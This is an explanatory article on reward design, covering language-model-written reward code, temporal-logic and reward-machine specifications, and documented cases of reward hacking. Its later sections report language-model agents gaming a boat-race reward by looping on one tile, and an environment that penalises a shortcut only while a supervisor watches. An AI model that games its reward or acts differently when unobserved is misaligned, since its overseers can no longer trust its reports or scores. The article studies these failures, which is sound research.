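# Reward functions written by language models, formal specifications and reward hacking

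## Rewards as code, formulas and state machines

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (for robots, usually a simulator, at least at first) and receives a number, the reward, after every action. Training changes the agent to increase its total reward. The agent gets no other information about what its designer wanted, so the rule that computes the reward is the entire objective, including any mistakes or omissions.

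Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand, as short programs, and language models can now write these programs too. Another approach replaces the program with a formal specification, which is an objective written in a language with exact semantics, such as a temporal logic or a finite-state machine. Part of the appeal is that people should be able to check the specification. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes finite-state machines that give rewards as "inherently more structured and verifiable" than ordinary reward functions. That may well be right, but an agent trained on such a machine wouldn't necessarily behave better. The differences between these forms are easiest to see when one small task is written in each, which first requires some vocabulary.

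### What training maximises

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, which is at most 1. Training produces a policy π(a | s), the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives a probability for each action in each state.

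One run from start to finish is an episode. Its discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

so with γ = 0.99 a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of the same reward today. The value of a policy, written J(π), is its average return, taken over the randomness in the environment and in the policy itself. A training algorithm runs the current policy, estimates which actions led to higher returns, and shifts the policy towards them, over and over. Nothing guarantees that this ends at the best possible policy, and it often doesn't.

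### The written objective and the intended task

The intended task is what the designer wants done, whether or not the written objective captures it correctly. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the written objective without achieving the intended task. It is usually called reward hacking when a policy trained on a reward function does it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the reward function somebody wrote (the proxy) with a true reward function that scores the intended task. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

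J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the written score but makes the real outcome worse. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each with a true value of 1. Suppose the written reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. If the written reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists and the proxy is safe to optimise. It isn't obvious in advance which omissions are harmless.

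This standard is strict because a single reversal anywhere among the policies under consideration makes the pair hackable, even if training would never reach those policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that exists before any optimisation. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward, and hacking means the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. In its traffic example, average speed is the proxy for commute time, and a driving policy counts as hacking if it does worse on the true reward than typical human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this second definition the less strict of the two. Roughly, a designer can use Skalse and colleagues' definition to judge whether optimisation could go wrong, and the second to judge whether it did worse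 than not optimising at all.

Both definitions assume a true reward function, which designers rarely have. In simulated control, they usually have to use a simple success test instead.

### DoorKey

DoorKey is a task in MiniGrid, an open-source package of small grid worlds. The agent must pick up a key, open a locked door with it and walk to a green goal square. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle (which opens the door), and drop and done, which it marks as unused. The built-in reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

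This reward describes the task well. Under the MiniGrid rules in *BabyAI* (2018), an agent can enter a doorway only when the door is open, so it can't reach the goal without first getting the key and opening the door. But an agent that starts out acting at random almost never completes all three steps in one episode, so nearly every return is 0 and the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Designers respond by adding shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress, but these can introduce flaws into the objective.

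### The task as reward code

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write shaping rewards for DoorKey. The lines below condense one of its first attempts, shortening names and omitting a penalty that applied late in the episode.

```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    r = reward                          # the built-in reward
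    event = info["event_text"].lower()
    if "key" in event and not state.get("key"):
        r += 0.2                        # first time the agent gets the key
        state["key"] = True
    if "opened door" in event and not state.get("door"):
        r += 0.25                       # first time the door opens
        state["door"] = True
    if state.get("key") and not state.get("door"):
        r += 0.01                       # every step between key and door
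    return r, state
```

The variable `state` stores information for one episode, which prevents the agent from receiving either milestone bonus twice in that episode. The last bonus has no such limit, and Wang and colleagues flag it as a cause of reward flooding, where small per-step rewards add up to more than the reward for finishing. Under another generated function, an agent learned to walk in circles.

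### The task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about order in time. Its basic units are propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the environment at a single step, such as "the robot is in the lab" (*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, 2026). Formulas combine propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and with operators that refer to later steps. The rules below follow *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) and the formal definitions in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026).

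| Operator | Read aloud | True at step t when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at step t + 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at step t or at some later step |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at step t and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at step t or some later step, and φ is true at every step from t until then |

DoorKey needs only one of them, used three times:

F(key ∧ F(door open ∧ F goal))

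Read from the outside in, the formula requires that the agent eventually (F) holds the key, and (∧) that at that step or later (F) the door is open, and (∧) that at that step or later (F) the agent is at the goal. *LTL2Action* (2021) uses the same nesting in MiniGrid for "reach red and then green".

The formula in the table doesn't force the three events to happen one after another, because "eventually" includes the present step. An agent that stands on the goal square with the key in hand and the door open behind it satisfies the whole formula at that single step. This does no harm in DoorKey, because the locked door enforces the order anyway. When the formula itself must enforce the order, a designer can insert "next" (X). For example, *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) uses F(button ∧ X(F cylinder)) for a robot that has to visit a button and then a cylinder.

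Standard LTL also describes infinite sequences, but episodes end. This hardly matters for the DoorKey formula, because once the agent has reached the goal, the formula is true whatever happens next. It matters more for "always" formulas, which no finite run can confirm, although one bad step refutes them. Brindise and colleagues therefore use a variant of LTL with rules for finite runs.

The larger difference from the code is that the formula contains no numbers. *SpecRLBench* (2026) describes the optimal policy under an LTL objective as the one that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Quick and slow successes count the same, whereas the built-in DoorKey reward is higher for quick ones. Ordinary training algorithms still need a numerical reward at each step, so somebody has to convert the formula into rewards. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued signals,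 supplies graded numbers called robustness scores. A theorem about shaping rewards also identifies a kind of shaping reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### The task as a reward machine

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and pays reward on its transitions. In the simple version that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, it has five parts:

- a finite set U of machine states
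- a starting state u₀ in U
- a set of end states
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives a number

Here σ is the set of propositions from a fixed list P that are true at the current step. At each step, the labelling function L(s, a, s′) computes σ from the environment's latest transition, and the machine then updates its state and outputs a reward. The policy receives the machine's state u along with the environment's state s. Without u, the same square of the grid could earn different rewards for reasons the agent couldn't observe.

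For DoorKey, Creus Castanver and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a machine with four states.

| State | Progress so far | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | no key | agent has the key | u1 | +0.2 |
| u1 | has the key | door is open | u2 | +0.3 |
| u1 | has the key | agent no longer has the key | u0 | −0.2 |
| u2 | door open | agent is at the goal | u3 | +1.0 |
| u3 | finished | anything | u3 | 0 |

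Any other event leaves the state unchanged and pays nothing. The machine's rewards come on top of the environment's own.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues use existing software to convert formulas like the DoorKey one into reward machines automatically. Their machines give a reward of 1 on the transition that completes the task and 0 on all others. GPT-4o's machine has the same structure as the formula, but nothing in the formula corresponds to its rewards of 0.2 and 0.3. These are shaping rewards, and choosing them was the same kind of judgement call that Claude Haiku made in Python.

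Code and reward machines overlap more than their notation suggests. In the general version of a reward machine, each state has its own reward function over s, a and s′. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that any reward function that depends only on the current step is therefore a reward machine with one state, even if it is a tangled Python function. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it can't keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a square, which code can do with one variable. A reward machine is easier to check only if it has a few meaningful states and fixed rewards for moving between them, and not every reward machine does.

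### Deciding that the door is open

The formula and the state machine both use the label "door open", but neither specifies how to detect an open door in the simulator. In Creus Castanver and colleagues' system, more Python code, also written by GPT-4o, does this. The function for this label, `is_door_in_env_open`, checks the grid square by square and returns true as soon as it finds an open door, regardless of which door it is or how it was opened. This works in DoorKey, which has only one door that starts locked. In a world with a second door that was already open, the machine would give the 0.3 reward for an open door as soon as the agent held a key.

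In another of their tasks, UnlockToUnlock, the reward machine gives a reward for the event `entered_goal_room`. The function that detects this event checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, and a comment in the code calls this an example check. The check may be accurate for that map, but someone who reads only the transition table will see a fitting event name and have no reason to look at the function. Creus Castanver and colleagues add that the labelling function could instead be a query to another AI model, in which case there would be no short program to read.

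### Two questions for an audit

Auditing a written objective means looking for behaviour that would score well but still fail the intended task. It involves two questions that are easy to confuse: what the text rewards, and what a strong optimiser will do with it.

It is easy to see what Claude Haiku's code rewards: 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door, the built-in reward for the goal, and 0.01 for each step the agent has the key while the door is shut. It is harder to tell which behavior the code favors, because the best policy also depends on the layout of the grid. Wang and colleagues train with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so holding the key forever with the door shut is worth 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1.0. If the agent has just picked up the key and is 5 steps from the door and 15 from the goal, finishing is worth up to about 1.15, so the best policy is to finish. If the door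 is 20 steps away and the goal 60, finishing is worth at most about 0.93, so in a long enough episode the best policy is to keep holding the key and leave the door shut. Training may also fail to produce the best policy. On an 8×8 grid, where distances are short, a trial run with Claude Haiku's full function reached the goal in only 29% of episodes.

GPT-4o's machine does better on the first question, because its maximum total reward is easy to work out from the table. The rewards on a successful run add up to 1.5, and losing the key subtracts exactly what picking it up added, so an agent can't raise the total by looping. The second question then depends largely on the labelling function, and on whether an agent can make one of its labels true in a way the designer didn't intend.

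### Author and form

Both people and language models write objectives as reward code and as formal specifications. Wang and colleagues, for example, include hand-written reward code that gives bonuses in DoorKey as a comparison. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses a hand-written formal specification, a three-state reward machine for a MiniGrid task that ends when the agent opens the door.

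| | Reward code | Formal specification |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Hand-written bonuses in Wang and colleagues | Three-state machine in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* |
| Language model | Claude Haiku's function in Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o's four-state machine in Creus Castanver and colleagues |

Comparing code from a language model with a formula from a careful expert changes both the author and the form, so a difference in reward hacking could come from either. The division between model-written and human-written rewards is also less clear in practice. GPT-4o's state machine for DoorKey needed no human correction, but its first machine for a related task, UnlockPickup, had no transition for an agent that drops the key, and a person had to point that out.

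## Reports of specification gaming in simulated control

Designers often discover a mistake in an objective only after training, when they see the agent behaving oddly. For decades researchers shared such cases mostly by word of mouth. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) gathered around 60 of them from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. The original reports are worth consulting because retellings tend to obscure the exact objective, the most important detail for comparing ways of writing objectives. The cases fall into five classes, according to where the fault lay.

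| Class | Where the fault lies | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable reward | The agent can collect a reward for partial progress over and over without finishing | A boat that circled for points; a bicycle that rode in circles |
| Wrong success condition | The test for success, or for a step towards it, accepts something else | A robot arm that flipped a brick; creatures that somersaulted instead of jumping |
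| Missing requirement | The objective omits something the designer took for granted | Creatures that fell over instead of walking |
| Simulator bug | The simulator computes something physically impossible, and the agent exploits it | Robots that vibrated across the floor; an aircraft brake with no force |
| Fooled judge | The sensor or person reporting success gets a misleading view | A gripper that only seemed to hold an object |

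Some cases fit two classes, and the boat is one of them.

### Repeatable rewards

CoastRunners is a computer game about racing boats. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company included the game in an internal benchmark and used its score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for progress around the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each pass to catch them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI proposed several general remedies, including imitating human players and having people rate episodes, but did not report fixing this reward.

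DeepMind describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, but in OpenAI's account they were closer to the entire objective. This difference affects how to fix the reward. Rewarding each target only once would have stopped the circling, but a boat could then have collected every target and stopped short of the finish line, because nothing in the reward required it to finish.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998) explains in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* that the only signal for balancing was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. The agent could turn the handlebars and lean, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

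Riding a bicycle to a distant goal takes more guidance, for the same reason that DoorKey does. In the usual account, the agent was rewarded for moving towards the goal and not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles and collected reward each time it headed towards the goal. The obvious fix is to penalize moving away as much as moving closer is rewarded, so that a full circle adds up to zero. GPT-4o's state machine for DoorKey does the same when the agent drops the key.

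### Wrong success conditions

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. With a reward only for a finished stack, the agent learned nothing, so they added intermediate rewards:

- 0.125 when the fingers were close to the first brick
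- 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 cm above the table
- 1.0 when the bricks were stacked

They also tried versions with smoothly varying rewards for getting closer.

According to their description of the 3 cm rule, this height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That was false in at least one version of the code, because it measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. DeepMind identifies this point as the bottom face. An agent that turned the brick upside down raised the bottom face and collected the grasping reward without grasping anything.

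The 0.25 was a fixed reward for raising the brick's bottom face above a threshold, although DeepMind's retelling suggests that the reward increased with height. Popov and colleagues also mention that agents with an average return above 100 could stack reliably, and a return that large is possible in 150 steps only if the agent receives the rewards at every step. Leaving the brick upside down for the whole episode would then have yielded at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 in grasping reward. Flipping was therefore probably far from the best policy, even under the faulty reward, but it was much easier to find than stacking.

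Another of their agents held the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The grasping reward was repeatable, much like the bonus for holding the key in Claude Haiku's DoorKey code. Popov and colleagues record no specific fix for either agent, but they found a way to avoid intermediate rewards. They started episodes at points along the path of an already trained controller, so that the new agent was sometimes only moments from a finished stack. The simple reward for success was then enough, and the agent learned the task within a million steps in every training run. This method requires a working controller or a human demonstrator to begin with.

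A repaired objective can fail in the same way as the original. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from a field in which a program copies and mutates candidate designs, then keeps the ones with the best scores. (These are cases of specification gaming but not reward hacking, since this kind of evolution doesn't train a policy on step-by-step rewards.) In one, a researcher named Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then switched to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started out lowest. Some creatures, built with a heavy head on top of a long pole, now scored almost ten times better by kicking the foot of the pole into the air as they toppled over. As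 with the Lego brick, the code measured height at a point that could rise without the body leaving the ground.

### Missing requirements

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks to move across land, scoring each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures grew tall and rigid and then fell over, which briefly made them very fast. Some somersaulted to get further. The score measured speed correctly but didn't include whether the creatures pushed themselves along, as Sims had wanted. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

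People who know a subject well can leave a lot out of an objective, as an example from lens design rather than control shows. An evolutionary program designed a set of lenses that performed twice as well as the two families of designs that earlier work had considered likely to be optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The formal specification allowed this, presumably because no optical engineer would have thought to forbid it.

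### Simulator bugs

Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots to travel across a floor. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Lehman and colleagues report that some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made their time steps so large that their undersides could sink into the floor between steps. The simulator then pushed them back out, and this force gave them extra energy on every step, so they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The researchers fixed this by increasing the damping on contact with the floor, raising the minimum robot size and changing how the simulator calculated the time step.

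In 1997 Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. A large enough force overflowed the number that stored it, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero, so the software got a perfect score for low stress by braking with enormous force. Lehman and colleagues do not describe a fix for this problem.

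Low stress and fast travel were reasonable objectives for these two tasks. Reading the objectives more carefully, whatever language they were written in, would not have revealed either bug. A result that came too easily revealed Feldt's bug.

### Fooled judges

Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people judge examples of an agent's behaviour, trained a model to predict those judgements, and used the predictions as the reward in place of a hand-written one. According to DeepMind, the agent in a grasping task learned to hover its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp to the human judge.

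DeepMind suggests that additional feedback can correct flaws in a learned reward, which works if the judge can recognise the mistake. Here the judge saw the scene through the same camera that the agent had learned to exploit, so when asked for more feedback from that angle, the judge would probably have approved the same trick. A labelling function has a similar weakness if it reads an image, but not if it reads the simulator's true object positions.

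### The limits of anecdotes

These reports don't show how often objectives fail. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which the objective worked as intended, so the collection can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It is also biased towards striking cases. A burning boat makes a better story than a controller that wastes a little fuel, although the second kind of fault is harder to spot and may be more common. However, Lehman and colleagues think that researchers fix most such faults without publishing them, so the true number could be much larger than the number reported.

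These collections are even less suited to comparing forms of objective, because nearly all the objectives in them were written by people as numerical scores. Far fewer researchers were training agents on temporal logic or reward machines, so the shortage of reports of gamed formulas is very weak evidence that formulas are harder to game. A shortage of reports about reward code written by language models is equally weak evidence, because such code hardly existed when most of these incidents happened.

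### Rewards made wrong on purpose

Experiments can measure how often specification gaming occurs, at least on a small scale. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents on each. A separate true reward measured how well the agents did at the intended task. The environments were road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river. The main experiments varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

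| Environment | Fault in the written reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Cost to health too small | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
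| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces the cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it dropped sharply at a particular network size. The clearest example is a highway where cars join from a ramp. The agent controls some of the cars, and its reward is the average speed of the traffic, a plausible substitute for short commutes. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but the people on the ramp were stuck and the average commute got much longer.

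In the COVID simulation, the agent could tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions each day. The larger networks tightened them early, before an outbreak was visible, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy was excellent for health and the economy, but the true reward also counted the political damage from restricting people who could see no reason for it.

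The insulin result is more debatable. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, which they were rewarded for, by using more insulin. With an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, the treatment cost more overall. This is a failure only if the patient prefers the cheapest treatment to the safest one.

Several of these faults match the classes above. Using average speed in place of commute time is a wrong success condition, and leaving out the political cost is a missing requirement. Penalties that are too small don't fit neatly into any class, but a requirement with almost no weight has much the same effect as a missing one. In Riverraid, some agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited a simulator bug. Their reward favoured staying alive without shooting, and they found a way to freeze the plane at the start of the level while the game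 ran on.

Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote these rewards to be wrong, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The count also depends on what "more capable" means. In Riverraid, when the reward put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but with longer training it rose at first and then fell.

The sudden drops matter most for auditing. A designer who tested the speed reward with a small network would have seen cars merging smoothly and might reasonably have approved it. Checking that the written reward usually agrees with the true one wouldn't have been a safe test either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases, even for trained agents. The speed reward on the merging road was the exception. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions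 with those of a smaller network that people had already judged acceptable. Each detector whose scores they report performed close to chance on at least one of the five test problems.

### Language models in the boat race

The agents described so far had no knowledge of their tasks before training. An agent built on a language model has some, so it might be expected to notice that driving in circles doesn't win a race. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small grid environments from 2017. Five of them have an observed reward, which the agent can train on, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. One of these, Boat Race, is a miniature of CoastRunners. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, which it can do by completing laps or by stepping back and forth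 over a single tile.

Çağatan and Zhao first ran four existing models without further training. GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps. They present failures like GPT-5-mini's as specification gaming, but that label fits poorly because the prompts mentioned neither a goal nor a reward. When they told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from about −9 to 22, so much of the original failure was evidently confusion about the task. Confusion could also produce good scores. In an environment that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a very high hidden reward because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for an item to collect.

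The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. In Boat Race, models of every size ended up stepping back and forth. Approximate scores for one of these models are below, next to those of the larger model that drove laps without being trained on the task.

| Model | Behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
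|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | Poor play | −24 | −23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | Back and forth on one tile | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Laps | 24 | 48 |

Training also improved the hidden reward, from −23 to about 0, so this model did not get worse at the intended task. It stalled there while getting much better at the written one. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the model is competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately and then never tries a lap. They may be right, but the table suggests a simpler problem. Laps earned only about two points more observed reward than the loop, so more exploration would not have helped much, since even a model that had tried both would have had very little signal favouring laps.

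The exploration argument fits better in Absent Supervisor, an environment where a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is watching. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 there and a hidden reward of about 25. To save money, Çağatan and Zhao stopped this run and the Boat Race run at the same size before training had settled. They tried several remedies in Absent Supervisor, including prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a training method that assigns credit to individual steps, but none changed the outcome.

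The study does show that the old boat failure can occur in a language-model agent, and that starting from a model with general knowledge is not enough to prevent it. OpenAI had suggested in 2016 that experience of many similar games might give an agent a kind of common sense about what a race is for. Qwen3-235B-Thinking seems to have something like this common sense, since it drove laps without being told to. But the models that Çağatan and Zhao trained were much smaller and played badly before training, so it is unknown whether a model that already drove laps would keep driving them after training on this reward.

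## How language models write and refine reward code

The language models in Çağatan and Zhao's experiments were the agents. A language model can also write the reward function for a different agent, as Claude Haiku did for DoorKey. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) described the best-known system for this. The system ran on an early version of GPT-4, so its scores are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still compare new systems with it and often keep its basic loop.

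Researchers designed reward functions by trial and error long before language models. Ma and colleagues, whose Eureka system automates this process, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported working this way and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal.

### Eureka's search loop

Eureka separates the reward function R, which it uses for training, from the fitness function F, which scores a finished policy on the task itself, for example by whether the robot opened the cabinet. As with DoorKey's built-in reward, agents often learn little from F directly. Eureka therefore searches for the reward program that leads to the best fitness:

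maximise F(A(R)) over reward programs R,

where A(R) is the policy that comes out of training on R. A person supplies F, a description of the task in words, and the simulator's source code. The search then runs as follows.

```
best = none
repeat 5 times:
    ask the language model for 16 reward programs
    for each program that runs:
        train a policy on it
        score the policy with F
    winner = the program with the highest score in this batch
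    summary = winner's score and reward components during training
    put winner and summary into the next prompt
    if winner scores higher than best: best = winner
return best
```

A script extracts the part of the source code that computes the agent's observations and adds it to the first prompt, so the model can see variables such as `object_rot` and `fingertip_pos`. The rest of the prompt is the task description and general advice on writing rewards. Some of the 16 programs crash, but in every environment at least one program from the first batch ran.

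Each program must return its reward components separately as well as their total. Eureka records every component at intervals during training, alongside the fitness score, and gives the model these numbers as text. The prompt includes instructions to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes, because training can't optimise it. The model then writes 16 new versions of the latest winning program, seeing only that program and its training summary.

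Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, generating up to 400 reward programs. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

### One program and its edits

In one example, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The code below condenses GPT-4's first reward function for this task and a later version.

```python
def first_version(object_rot, goal_rot, object_pos, fingertip_pos):
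    rot_diff = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
    nearest = min(norm(tip - object_pos) for tip in fingertip_pos)
    return exp(-20 * rot_diff) + nearest

def later_version(object_rot, goal_rot, object_pos, fingertip_pos, object_angvel):
    rot_diff = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
    nearest = min(norm(tip - object_pos) for tip in fingertip_pos)
    rotation = exp(-30 * rot_diff)           # constant changed from 20
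    closeness = exp(-10 * nearest)           # formula changed
    speed = norm(object_angvel)
    spin = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0   # new component
    return 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * spin
```

The first version adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so it rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away. The later version corrects this with a term that is largest at contact.

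The new spin component, called `angular_velocity_penalty` in the original code, is also flawed because the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. It subtracts almost 0.2 just above the threshold of 0.5, but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. In another search on the same task, GPT-4 added a penalty with the same shape and explained that it would discourage large angular velocities. The fitness score, which counts consecutive successful turns, rose from 9.29 to 10.43, but with one training run per program, that increase could easily be noise. The loop only compares scores, so no step checks whether a formula does what the model said it would.

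### Eureka against expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 types of robot, including four-legged robots, a quadcopter and pairs of dexterous hands. They compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who built the tasks. To score each final reward, they used it in five new training runs, took the highest fitness among ten checkpoints in each run, and averaged the five results.

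Eureka matched or beat the expert reward on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%), including all nine tasks from one benchmark and 15 of 20 two-handed tasks from another. The average normalised improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the fitness function and 1 is the result of the expert reward. Because a few tasks had very large scores, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

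Both the iterations and the summaries seem to matter. Two rounds of 16 programs did better than one round of 32. When the model received only the fitness score, without the component values, the average normalised score on the nine-task benchmark fell by 28.6%, and it fell further on the more complicated robots.

The comparison favored the expert rewards because the training settings had been tuned for them. But it also favored Eureka, which had chosen its rewards over hundreds of training runs using F, the same fitness function used in the final comparison. The 83% shows that the search is good at raising F. Whether the robots did the intended tasks better depends on how well F measures those tasks.

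### Good scores from unfamiliar code

Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had simply rewritten expert rewards from its training data. For each step that agents took while training on Eureka's rewards, they computed both Eureka's reward and the expert's, then correlated the two. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though Eureka's reward led to much better fitness than the expert's.

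In one of these negative cases, with a correlation of −0.30, a robot arm opens a cabinet drawer. Two terms in the reward code, each at most 1, reward the gripper for being near the handle. A third grows exponentially as the drawer opens and reaches about 2,400 at the point that counts as success, so the program in effect rewards almost nothing except opening the drawer.

Another is a program for the object-turning hand, with a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45. The program represents orientations as quaternions, which are lists of four numbers, and takes the dot product d of the object's quaternion and the target's. It replaces d with the smaller of d and 1 − d, and gives a reward of exp(−0.5 × the result). A comment in the code gives the range of the result as 0 to 1, which is wrong because d can be as low as −1.

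| d | Position of the object | Orientation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the target | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | A third of a turn away | 0.78 |
| 0 | Half a turn away | 1.00 |
| −1 | At the target | 1.65 |

The term works even though an object half a turn away earns as much as one at the target. Every orientation has two quaternions, each the negative of the other, so d = −1 is also a perfect match. The reward is lowest at d = 0.5 and rises in both directions, both of which lead to the target. However, the comment beside the term is wrong, and its variable `q_dist` isn't a distance.

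An auditor therefore can't reliably judge reward code by how closely it resembles an expert's, or by its comments and variable names. The remaining options are to work through the formulas, as above, or to trust the fitness score. An auditor who trusts the score has at best audited the fitness function, not the reward code.

### The fitness function as a specification

For the two-handed tasks, nearly every fitness function is a yes-or-no test of the simulator's state. Such a test could serve as a proposition in temporal logic, and putting "eventually" in front of it would make a formula. So Eureka still needs a person to write a short specification, and the language model writes a shaping reward that helps an agent satisfy it.

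The specifications in Ma and colleagues' benchmarks leave out a lot.

| Task | What the description asks for | What the fitness function measures |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Forward progress |
| Kettle | Hold a kettle and a bucket, and pour water from one into the other | Whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket |
| Bottle cap | Open a bottle with two hands without dropping the cap | Whether a distance, presumably from cap to bottle, exceeds 0.03 |
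| Swing cup | Hold a cup with two hands and swing it | Whether the cup is within 45 degrees of a target rotation |

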